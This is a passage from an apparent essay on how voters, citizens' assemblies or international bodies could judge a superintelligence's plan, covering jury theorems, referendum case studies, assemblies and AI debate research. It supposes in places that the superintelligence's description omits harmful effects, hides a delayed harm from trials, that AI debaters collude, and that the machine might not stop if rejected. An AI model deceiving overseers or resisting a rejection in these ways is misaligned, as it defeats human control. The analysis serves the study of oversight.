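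Even weak dependence between voters can make a large electorate repeat one person's mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models with an opinion leader, whose judgement each voter copies with some probability *q*. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − *q*) × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the voter's own judgement is right. If *p* is 55%, this drops below one half once *q* passes about 9%. So if one person in ten copies the leader, a very large electorate will still repeat almost every mistake the leader makes. If *p* is 70%, *q* has to exceed about 29% for this to happen.

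When a superintelligence describes its own plan, the description becomes this sort of shared source. The superintelligence would write the text, or at least supply the predictions that newspapers, governments and campaigners on both sides used in their summaries. If the description always made approval look wise, anyone who relied on it would approve every plan, and *r* would equal the share of the superintelligence's plans that were good.

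Lively disagreement wouldn't remove the problem, because people can argue about a plan while sharing a false belief about it. The two campaigns might spend a year debating whether longer life is worth the ban on rivals, without either knowing about a third effect that the description left out. Juries have the same problem on a smaller scale. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' votes all depend on one body of evidence, and that Condorcet's model wrongly assumes each juror has separate access to the truth.

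A later theorem, which the encyclopedia prefers to Condorcet's, takes account of the circumstances voters share. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling equals the chance that the shared circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the chance that they favour neither answer. If the plan's description pointed readers towards the right answer in 60% of cases, misled them in 20% and did neither in the remaining 20%, the ceiling would be 70%. A landslide would then be much weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everyone would have drawn the same conclusion from the same material.

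All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. "Does the treatment stop ageing?" has one, but "Should one AI go unrivalled for ever?" also depends on values. According to the encyclopedia, this does not rule the theorems out, since there may be facts about what is best for a society, but ambiguity is a more common problem. A vote on the ageing plan would be very ambiguous. Some voters would ask what is best for humanity and others what is best for their own family, and the majority could be wrong on both questions.

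### Borrowing other people's knowledge

People routinely make good decisions about things they don't understand. They take medicines whose chemistry they can't explain, because a doctor they trust recommended them. Political scientists call the voting equivalent a shortcut or cue, such as an endorsement. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, quoted in a Newswise release (1998), held that a reasoned choice does not require full information, only "the ability to predict the consequences of actions".

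The classic evidence comes from five rival insurance measures on the California ballot in 1988. They were complicated and cut across party lines, and the insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, some of it through groups that sounded like consumer organisations. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked voters about the content of the measures and whether they knew the industry's position on each. He compared badly informed voters with those who knew both.

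On Proposition 103, sponsored by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, badly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted within one percentage point of well-informed voters, while the gap for those who did not know it was 49 points. A pre-election poll in the Los Angeles Times (*Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*) had Nader's measure ahead by 50% to 34% and the industry's no-fault plan behind by 28% to 55%. Proposition 103 was the only one of the five measures to pass. Advertising on that scale had not stopped voters from working out which groups supported which measures.

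The published gap is partly a product of how Lupia scored knowledge. Respondents got credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone who skipped a question could count as well informed, and random guessing often produced a high score. Under a stricter score, badly informed voters with the cue differ from the best-informed group by about 3 to 8 points across the five measures, and those without it by about 11 to 36. This still supports the main finding, but less strongly. Whatever the scoring, the study measured whether people voted like the well informed, which is useful only if the well informed were right about what the measures would do.

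Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested that assumption more directly in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. On election day in 2008, their student interviewers questioned 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview, they asked whether people favoured much more renewable energy even if bills rose. Several minutes later, they asked how people had voted, what the measure required, and which side the power companies were on. The companies had funded most of a $30 million campaign against it.

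Only 2.4% answered all three knowledge questions correctly. Voters who knew the facts, voters who knew the companies' position and voters who knew neither were about equally likely to vote in line with their stated preference. About 26% of the sample voted against their stated preference, mostly by voting no. Of those who favoured renewable energy, 35.7% voted no, while 12.5% of those who did not favour it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues read this as support for an older idea, the "defensive no", in which people reject a complicated measure to protect themselves.

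Some voters who wanted renewable energy may have voted no because they thought Proposition 7 was a bad law, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Better-educated voters and those who knew more about politics in general were more likely to vote no, which fits this explanation. Fewer voters would be expected to oppose renewable energy and vote yes, since few people who dislike an aim will vote for a law that pursues it. The ageing plan would produce the same imbalance. Many people who want an end to ageing would vote no because of the ban on rivals, and a pollster who asked only about ageing would mistake them for confused voters.

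Switzerland has a longer record, with national votes on several questions in most years. In *Direct Democratic Choice*, Kriesi (2005) used surveys covering almost two decades of these votes. He found that voters commonly relied on arguments about the measure itself, and that people who knew or cared less leaned more on shortcuts such as following a party or keeping things as they were. The overall results are consistent with this. Swiss voters accept only about one in ten citizens' initiatives, which government and parliament usually oppose, but roughly three quarters of the constitutional changes that parliament proposes. Even when in doubt, they approve many proposals from a parliament they broadly trust and can vote out of office.

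### Four votes on hard questions

Austria had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to start it up. The government had arranged public discussions between experts for and against nuclear power, expecting them to reassure people, but they showed the public that the experts disagreed. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and the plant has never produced nuclear power. Doubt about reactors was only one influence on the result. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. Voters chose to leave the plant idle even though the money was already spent, but a slightly less partisan campaign might have reversed the result.

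Twenty years later, doubt helped a technology. In June 1998 the Swiss voted on a gene protection initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Scientists marched against it in Zurich and Geneva, and about two thirds of voters rejected it. The research was already under way, so uncertain voters who preferred to leave things alone helped the geneticists by voting no. In 2005, about 56% of Swiss voters did approve a restriction, but only for farming and for five years.

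The two countries' votes suggest that whoever words the question has a large advantage. Voters' doubts favour letting ageing continue if the question is "May the superintelligence proceed?", but they favour the superintelligence if it is "Shall we stop it?" The Swiss moratorium also suggests that people who are unsure about a permanent rule may accept a temporary one, which the ageing plan does not offer.

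Chile's vote of September 2022 is the closest of the four to a decision on an entire plan. An elected convention had written a new constitution of 388 articles, covering everything from water rights to the courts, and voters had to accept or reject it as a whole. About 62% rejected it. Less than two years earlier, 78% had voted to replace the existing constitution, which dated from the military dictatorship. The two electorates differed, because voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in 2022, and millions more people took part the second time. Some voters objected to particular provisions, and a text that long gave almost anyone something to fear. Others distrusted the convention, and false stories circulated that the state would take people's homes.

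Many opponents had promised a better draft. A second body, dominated by the right, wrote one, and in December 2023 about 56% of voters rejected that too. The old constitution stayed in force, even though a large majority had asked to replace it. Voters could likewise reject the ageing plan in the hope of a better one, then find that no later version wins a majority either.

In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to add to their constitution a body called the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice, which would advise parliament and government. Parliament would have decided its composition and powers afterwards. Opponents campaigned on the missing detail with the slogan "If you don't know, vote no". Early polls had shown around 60% in favour, but about 60% voted against, including a majority in every state.

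Biddle and colleagues (2023) surveyed Australians for *Detailed analysis of the 2023 Voice to Parliament Referendum* and concluded that people voted no because they did not want division and were sceptical of rights that only some Australians would hold. These are objections to the proposal, and more information might not have changed them. The slogan may have helped the no campaign mainly by making a no vote respectable for people who had not followed the debate.

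Voting no when you don't understand a plan is better advice than its critics allowed. Let *G* be the gain from approving a good plan and *L* the loss from approving a bad one, both measured against the default, which is what happens if the plan is rejected. A voter who thinks the plan is good with probability *x* should approve it only if *x* × *G* exceeds (1 − *x*) × *L*, that is, if *x* is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). If a bad plan would do nine times as much harm as a good one would do good, she needs to be more than 90% sure. A voter who doesn't understand the plan then has a sound reason to vote no, particularly if it can be put to a vote again. The advice is weaker when the default is terrible. A woman of ninety, for example, is likely to die soon under the default, so she loses little from a bad plan that she wouldn't have lost anyway, and she may die before a second vote.

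All four cases ended in a no, so they can't show how often doubt leads voters to reject a plan. In 2016 a majority of British voters chose to leave the European Union without knowing what would replace membership, because enough of them disliked membership more than they feared the alternative. An electorate desperate for the treatment might likewise approve a plan it understood no better than Australians understood the Voice.

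### When the experts don't understand it either

In each of these votes, some people knew the subject well. Nuclear engineers understood the reactor at Zwentendorf, and any patient lawyer could follow the Chilean draft. Rost gives the example of a judge's 200-page opinion. Most people will never read it, but a determined reader can follow it because judge and reader think in broadly the same way. Voters who don't understand a plan can rely on experts who do, but if the superintelligence's reasoning is beyond every human, no human expert will understand it either.

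According to Lupia and McCubbins's theory, an endorsement informs a voter only if the endorser knows something the voter doesn't and the voter has reason to trust the endorser. Burnett and colleagues say that penalties for lying, ways to check claims, and public records of each side's spending can provide such a reason. California's power companies were useful endorsers because they understood electricity and everyone understood their motive. The $30 million they spent also showed how much the outcome mattered to them.

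A superintelligence would know more than any voter, but voters would find it hard to trust. They might not detect a lie, and might have no way to punish one. They also couldn't treat the effort it put into its case as a sign of honesty, because a machine that can write a million pages of supporting analysis overnight gives up very little by doing so. Human endorsers' motives would be easier to judge, since voters could often guess why a government, a church or a pharmaceutical company was for or against the plan. But if an endorser didn't understand the plan, its position would reflect only those motives and not any knowledge of what the plan would do.

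The damage would vary from clause to clause. Defence ministries know what it would mean to give up their AI programmes permanently, so their opposition to the ban would be informative. Doctors know how to run a trial, but no profession has experience judging whether a superintelligence's description leaves something out. Yet an endorsement covers the whole plan, so a trusted cancer specialist's "yes" might reassure people about clauses she can judge no better than they can.

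Lupia's doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), models a situation much like ratification, in which an agenda setter proposes an alternative to the status quo and voters choose between the two. He found that when voters lack information, the outcome matches what a fully informed majority would want only if there are enough credible participants to take cues from. Without them, even rational voters can bring about the result they like least. The same theory underlies his evidence that uninformed voters do well, but a plan that nobody understands is a case where they can do very badly.

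Voters who don't fully understand a plan can still partly judge it by its results, because checking a result is often easier than understanding how someone reached it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very large groups might approach infallibility only where each member can generate fresh evidence, as when many doctors run separate tests on the same patient. A hundred countries could give the ageing treatment to their own volunteers, monitor them with their own instruments and publish the results before the vote. This would improve the verdict's accuracy more than adding another billion voters, since it would replace part of the superintelligence's description with independent evidence. But the trials would have to last for decades to show much about ageing, and they couldn't detect a harm that the superintelligence had designed to appear after the trials ended.

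No comparable trial exists for the ban. A world could live with a single AI for ten years to see how it went, but by the end the AI might be too strong to remove, and ten good years would be weak evidence about the next thousand. Rost also raises the difficulty of choosing what to measure. People might agree to judge the trial by health, income and reported happiness, but the superintelligence could be the only party able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people cared about.

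### AI explainers and AI opponents

An AI that answers each voter's questions would reduce the time and effort needed to study a plan, which was half of Downs's problem. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, some of whom researched political issues by talking to a chatbot and others by searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about as much. This is reassuring about current chatbots and ordinary political questions, but the chatbot gave people no better an understanding than they could have found for themselves. Voters researching the ageing plan might find no information that was independent of the AI.

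Explainers would also increase dependence between voters. If most people consulted a few AI models that had learned from similar data, each person would feel better informed while the electorate's errors became more alike. In the formula above, raising individual accuracy from 55% to 70% does almost nothing for a large electorate, whose *M* is already close to 1, whereas raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts overall accuracy from 0.80 to 0.64. An explainer is worth having if it makes the shared signal more reliable by enough to pay for this, or if people would otherwise be worse than a coin toss. It should therefore come from somebody other than the plan's author, and several unrelated explainers would be better than one excellent one. (An explainer could also manipulate people on purpose, which good design of this kind would not prevent.)

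A more ambitious remedy is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave AI debaters a story that the judges could not read and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Voters would be in roughly the same position as those judges, since the AI would have access to something they could not examine.

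Unlike voters judging a superintelligence's plan, the judges in that experiment had no strong feelings about the story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested claims about COVID-19 and climate change on judges with mainstream views and judges who were sceptical. Judges were 4 to 10% more accurate after hearing two AIs argue opposite sides than after consulting a single AI adviser. Sceptics improved too, but less than judges with mainstream views. Voters who hear AIs debate a plan should therefore judge it more accurately than voters who hear only the superintelligence's own explanation.

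It is much less clear that debate would still help if the gap in ability were large. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser across the tasks. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and results on other kinds of task were mixed. A hidden text is the easy case, because a debater can quote the decisive sentence and the judge can recognise it. A debater could not do this if the flaw in a plan lay in a chain of reasoning that no human can follow.

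The opponent would also need to be nearly as capable as the superintelligence, or it would miss important flaws. The ageing plan would outlaw rival AIs that strong, so the opponent would have an obvious motive to defeat the plan and might exaggerate its flaws. Two copies of the superintelligence would be equally capable, but they might share blind spots or cooperate. The Austrian experience suggests that ordinary people who watch experts disagree may conclude only that the matter is uncertain and vote for the default, whichever side is right.

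Debaters on opposing sides would be most useful when their arguments rest on something people can check for themselves. An opponent might point out that the treatment requires a booster every ten years that only the superintelligence can make. Chemists could confirm this, and every voter would understand what it means to depend on one supplier to stay alive. If the opponent found no such problem, voters still would not know whether the plan was sound or the opponent had missed something.

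## Can a citizens' assembly judge the plan on everyone's behalf?

Members of a citizens' assembly would have far more reason to study the ageing plan than voters in a worldwide ballot would. In an assembly of 101 people, if each of the other 100 members is equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote decides the result with probability C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. If the right decision is worth $10 million to her, the expected benefit of choosing correctly is about $800,000, compared with one cent in the earlier example of a worldwide vote. Even if each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes, her chance of deciding the result is still about 1%.

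The other eight billion people would then depend on how closely those 101 resembled them, and on what the 101 had heard.

### From the letter to the vote

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly typical procedure. The centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025.

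1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. The organisers sent each person a short questionnaire and asked whether they could attend for four days. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing.
2. The organisers then held a stratified lottery (the general term for choosing people by lot is sortition). They grouped the volunteers by age, sex, education and political position, set a target for each group, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to come as close as possible to every target at once. They drew 40 members and made further draws to replace anyone who refused.
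3. On the first day, members agreed rules for their discussions. A professor explained how AI works, and two members of the Swiss parliament talked with them about regulation.
4. On the second day, members heard and questioned expert witnesses, then wrote down what they had learned.
5. They worked mostly in small groups, under rules meant to balance speaking time. The groups reduced eight clusters of issues to five and drafted proposals on each.
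6. On the last day, the whole assembly debated the drafts, voted on which to keep, and watched on a large screen as the wording changed. It approved 20 proposals.

The small groups are supposed to give quieter members a chance to speak, but they don't give everyone equal influence. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a chapter by Sharoff, who argues that deliberation often favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument. A retired lawyer would probably have more influence over an assembly's view of the ban on rival AIs than a farm worker with equally good reasons.

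An assembly with only a veto would have nothing to draft, so it could spend the last two steps questioning more witnesses. It would finish with a secret ballot on the whole plan.

### A hundred people, and those who stayed at home

Suppose that a share *p* of the population would approve the plan after going through the same deliberation. A purely random assembly of *n* people will usually come close to that share, and the 95% margin of error is

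1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the population is evenly split, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for an assembly of 100, 15 for one of 40, and 3 for one of 1,000. If 55% of people would approve the plan after deliberating, an assembly of 101 would still reject it about one time in six. A vote of 75 to 26 is therefore good evidence of what the wider public would have decided in the members' place, but a vote of 53 to 48 is hardly any evidence.

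Stratifying the lottery reduces the error less than one might expect. Suppose half the population is old, and 70% of the old but 30% of the young would approve the plan. Giving each group half the seats in an assembly of 100 lowers the margin of error from 9.8 percentage points to 9.0, because most of the disagreement is within each age group.

People who decline to serve are a harder problem. In Switzerland, only 2.5% of those invited were willing to attend. Among the people who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a university-level education and 11% placed themselves well to the right politically. Among those who also volunteered, 49% had a university-level education and 7% placed themselves well to the right. The lottery partly corrected this, and the shares in the final assembly were about 38% and 8%. But nine out of ten of those invited never answered the questionnaire, and the organisers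 suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew too little about AI.

A lottery can correct only for traits that the organisers have measured. If opinion on the ageing plan is evenly divided, but 3% of supporters and only 2% of opponents are willing to serve, 60% of the volunteers will be supporters, even if they match the population perfectly by age, sex and education. This 10-point error is as large as the sampling error of a 100-person assembly, and enlarging the assembly doesn't reduce it. Organisers can ask people's opinion of the plan in advance and stratify by that too. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would reduce the error further, but few governments would want to compel people to serve for months.

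The lottery also has to be run honestly. In 2018 the Irish assembly removed seven replacement members after it emerged that a recruiter had found them through acquaintances instead of at random. They had joined after the assembly voted on abortion, so they didn't affect that vote.

### What governments and voters did with the verdicts

British Columbia gave its assembly more power than most. In 2004 the Canadian province brought together 160 citizens and a chair to review its voting system, and its government promised in advance to put any proposal to a referendum. The citizens were a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts, plus two Indigenous members. After almost a year, the assembly voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members. In the May 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal,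 with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government required 60%. When the province voted again in 2009, support was 39%.

About 95% of the assembly had been in favour, compared with 58% of the electorate, and sampling error can't explain a gap that size. Eleven months of study had evidently changed the members' minds in ways most voters had not shared.

In Ireland, the two votes were much closer together. An assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. In its final ballots, 64% of the members who voted supported allowing abortion for any reason, usually with a time limit, which was more liberal than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee drew on much of the assembly's work, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters repealed the ban. However, about three quarters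 of voters told an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ that they had always known how they would vote. The assembly may have mattered most by showing nervous politicians that the public would accept change.

A later Irish assembly, also made up of 99 citizens and a chair, recommended constitutional changes on the family and on care. It wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government proposed only that the state would "strive" to do so. In March 2024 voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7% and the care amendment by 73.9%. Some opponents thought the wording was too vague and others thought it was too weak, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would have judged the assembly's own proposals. The ageing plan would avoid this problem because nobody could rewrite it between an assembly and a referendum.

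The closest precedent for ratifying a technical plan is South Korea's 2017 deliberation on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on a promise to scrap them, but more than a quarter of the work was already complete. His government paused construction and said it would respect the public's decision. A committee surveyed about 20,000 people, then drew 500 of them by lottery, stratified by sex, age and opinion of the reactors. Members studied for about a month, and 471 completed the final three-day forum. In the first survey, about 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to cancel them and 36% were undecided. In the final vote, 59.5% chose to finish them, and the government resumed construction.

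A little over half of the members also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, so they had not simply come to like it. They seem to have judged the two half-built reactors separately from the question of what to build next. The Austrians who voted on Zwentendorf had less chance to make that distinction.

The French climate convention had a broader task and a vaguer promise. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 citizens met over seven sessions to work out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly, and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or into regulations. He rejected three at the outset, and his government weakened many others. In 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that advocates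 government by lottery, claims that more than 60% of the proposals are now policy, but any such figure depends on whether weakened proposals count. The promise would have been easier to enforce if it had concerned a single yes-or-no question, as in South Korea.

### Sending the panel's findings to every voter

The US state of Oregon uses small panels of voters to inform referendums. Under its Citizens' Initiative Review, about 20 to 24 voters, chosen to resemble the electorate, spend several days questioning independent experts and the campaigners for and against a ballot measure. They then write a one-page statement giving their main findings and the number of panellists on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it posts to voters.

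John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues evaluated the first reviews, held in 2010. In one, the panel voted 21 to 3 against Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders. In an online experiment shortly before the election, about two thirds of people who had not seen the panel's one-page statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who had just read it. Yet the measure passed with about 57% of the vote, and fewer than half of voters had heard of the review. Later studies found that readers of such statements also answered more factual questions correctly, even when the facts went against their own side.

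In the state's 2014 vote on labelling genetically modified food, a panel of 20 people split 11 to 9 against the measure, which then lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The election was close enough that the panel's statement could have decided it, though nobody knows if it did. A different draw of 20 people could easily have produced a majority in favour, since the sampling error for a panel that size is about 22 points. The panel's findings were still useful, but voters should have given its 11-to-9 count almost no weight.

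### How much power have assemblies on AI had?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such bodies. Its Democracy Levels measure how much power an authority that could decide alone, such as a company or a government, has transferred to a democratic process.

| Level | What the public process does | Example | Equivalent for the ageing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
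| L0 | Nothing | A company writes its AI's rules alone | The builders decide |
| L1 | Advises | Meta's Community Forums | The builders hear an assembly and then decide |
| L2 | Makes a decision that stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | None of the cases here | A no stops the plan unless the builders override it under such a procedure |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | South Korea's reactors, by political promise | A no stops this plan |
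| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition arises | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts | Every plan goes to an assembly |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen | None of the cases here | The public also controls the rules of ratification |

Meta has run the largest deliberations connected with AI. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that its first Community Forum, in 2022, gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long they should keep data. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so these forums could describe informed opinion far more precisely than an assembly of 40. But Ovadya and colleagues rate the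 AI forums at L1 because the forums only informed Meta's decisions.

They rate the company's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, which bind Meta, but the board wasn't designed to represent the public. The representative body had no such power over Meta.

The assemblies of 2025 and 2026 ranked no higher on the scale. The Swiss assembly's 20 proposals were advisory. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states, who gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI as one topic among many. The Commission said these would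 inform its work, which again puts the panel at L1.

No worldwide assembly has judged AI either. The Global Citizens' Assembly that began in January 2026, with 105 members, was about how to feed everyone while tackling climate change (*Climate and food from a global perspective*). A coalition called Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to put citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026), calls for a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, on how fast the most advanced systems should develop.

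One American proposal would go higher than L1 and looks more like ratification. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected citizens serving for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out an AI model's values, from candidates written by AI companies, research groups and members of the public. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. The council could choose only from texts written by others, but it would have several to compare, while the ageing plan's judges would have only one.

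Ovadya and colleagues think the case for giving up power to a democratic process is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, they can't reasonably opt out, and enough is at stake to justify running the process. A permanent ban on rival AIs meets all three conditions. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against granting binding power to a process that leaves its members uninformed or can't resist manipulation, since this would lock in a bad decision. The authority giving up power must also be able to bind itself, technically as well as legally. South Korea's government could order builders back to work, but an assembly's rejection of a superintelligence's plan would be binding only if the machine had to stop. The top half of the scale therefore depends on an engineering problem that no assembly can solve.

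### Why should everyone else accept it?

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who proposed the global assembly, made a theoretical case for trusting ordinary people. She drew on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In their model, each person searches for better answers to a hard problem in their own way until they get stuck. Experts with similar training tend to get stuck in the same places. In a varied group, someone else can usually carry on from there, so under certain conditions a random group of reasonably able people does better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. Landemore illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror notices marks on a witness's nose and the jury realises that she wears glasses, which casts doubt on what she claimed to have seen from her bed.

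In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem has little content, because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. One assumption is that someone in the group can improve on any answer short of the best, and another is that members will recognise the better answer when they see it. Neither is obviously true of a superintelligence's plan. Giving the assembly only a veto removes much of the remaining benefit, because members who think of an improvement can't adopt it. Diversity still has a more modest benefit, since a nurse, a soldier and a shopkeeper would probably think of different ways the ban could go wrong, which makes them more likely than three professors of computer science to find a reason to refuse.

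Even if an assembly judges well, the philosopher Cristina Lafont denies that this entitles it to decide for everyone. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that members resemble the public when they arrive but no longer do when they vote, because the evidence and discussion have changed their opinions, as intended. An outsider can't tell whether she would have changed her mind in the same way or ended up in the assembly's minority. If the verdict binds her anyway, she must defer blindly to people she did not choose and cannot dismiss. In British Columbia, for example, a voter who knew only that 146 of the 153 members had backed the new system could not infer that she would have backed it too, and 42% of voters did not back it.

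Lafont would still let assemblies alert the public to a neglected issue or challenge a settled majority, as long as they have to persuade other citizens rather than decide for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* makes a related complaint that research on AI and democracy concentrates on temporary bodies like these when it should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

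Deferring to an assembly is defensible for ordinary policy, where the next government can reverse a bad decision. Everybody already defers to courts, regulators and central banks, mostly without reading their reasons. An assembly could publish its evidence, its arguments and the size of its minority, so anyone who read them would not be deferring blindly. Everyone also has the same chance of being selected, which isn't true of judges. The case is much weaker for the ban on rivals, because people who deferred to the assembly and later read its evidence could not act on what they learned.

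Another reply is that deferring to an assembly can be sensible. Surveys of British Columbia's voters found that some people who knew little about the proposed voting system supported it because they knew that ordinary citizens had designed it. Lupia and McCubbins would call that a useful cue, since the assembly's members knew more than the voters and had no obvious reason to mislead them. Lafont could respond that these people were still deferring. But they had their own ballots and could have ignored the advice, which answers the most important part of her objection.

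That suggests holding an assembly first and a referendum second. The assembly would spend months on the plan and send every voter a short statement of its findings, as in Oregon, before the electorate decided. Landemore herself favours combining the two. In Fortune (2023), she, Andrew Sorota and Tang proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. Her more recent plan would hold assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results. But this puts the assembly last, and her proposed constitution for AI would have moral weight rather than legal force. To satisfy Lafont, a binding decision on the ageing plan would need the referendum to come last.

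When a referendum follows the assembly, voters may overrule an assembly that understood the plan better than they did, as Oregon's voters did on Measure 73. Holding a referendum only if the assembly approves the plan would save time, but 101 people could then deny the treatment to everyone who is about to die of old age. Those people would be deferring to the assembly as blindly as anyone bound by its approval. For a decision this large and permanent, Lafont is right that voters should have the last word. Landemore's argument and the Oregon experiment together are a good reason for voters to hear from an assembly first.

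### Five witnesses, one source

All of this assumes that members hear from people who know different things. In South Korea, supporters and opponents of the reactors both supplied material, and each side had specialists who could challenge the other's figures. In Switzerland, a professor from the centre that organised the assembly gave the introductory talk and was also one of the main witnesses on the second day. Members gave the centre 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. Nothing suggests that he misled them, but they might have given the same score if he had done so skilfully.

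The experts who advise an assembly on a superintelligence's plan may all depend on the superintelligence's own description of it, so their agreement could be weak evidence that the plan is safe. Suppose the assembly starts out thinking the plan is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then hears five experts, each right 70% of the time, who all say it is safe. If they reached that conclusion independently, the odds that the plan is safe rise from 1:1 to (0.7 / 0.3)⁵, or about 69:1, a probability of almost 99%. If they all simply relied on the superintelligence's description, and that description is right 70% of the time, the probability is only 70%.

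If members need to be more than 90% sure, as in the earlier example, an assembly that counts witnesses would approve the plan, while one that counts sources would reject it. Small-group discussion can worsen the mistake of counting witnesses, because each member hears the others repeat the same evidence and grows more confident.

AI could also enter the process before any witness speaks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes an assembly on climate policy of 50 residents in a district of Seoul. An AI sorted other citizens' comments for them, found relevant answers in the news and summarised the results. The paper also records a warning that AI moderators who interview the public gain real power by deciding what to ask, what to remember and how to convey people's answers. The Swiss members deliberated without AI, and an assembly on the ageing plan would have good reason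 to do the same or to use only tools that the superintelligence had no part in making.

The shared source is less of a problem for questions of value. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society wants and how much risk it will accept, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical fault. The Swiss assembly supports the first claim. After four days, its members did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on its autonomy. They didn't need expert knowledge of machine learning to reach that view. They could debate whether any AI should go unrivalled for ever in the same way, even if every technical witness had read the same description.

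The essay also suggests using assemblies to review afterwards whether institutions acted properly. That would be too late for an irreversible plan, so the assembly's powers before the vote matter more. It should be able to choose its own witnesses and ask each of them how they know what they claim. It should also be able to order tests by laboratories that the superintelligence does not supply or advise, and adjourn until the results arrive. Landemore and Tang see a smaller version of this problem in today's AI industry. Landemore argues that evaluators can't reassure a rival when the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they use. If nobody can test the claim that the plan contains nothing beyond its description, members should treat it as the word of one interested party, even if many professors repeat it.

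## Could an international body decide for humanity?

A vote in one country leaves out almost everyone the ageing plan would bind. Americans are about 4% of humanity. If an American company built the superintelligence and only Americans voted, the ban on rival AIs would apply to a laboratory in Bangalore, but nobody in India would have a say. In an international body, every country could at least have a representative.

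There is also a practical reason to ask governments, which is that they control armies, courts and power grids. A vote against a plan would have little effect unless they were willing to enforce it. Some governments matter far more than others. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the UN's scientific panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If both accepted an international body's decision, they could probably enforce it. But their strength also gives them a reason to refuse any rule that would let weaker states outvote them.

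### How states vote now

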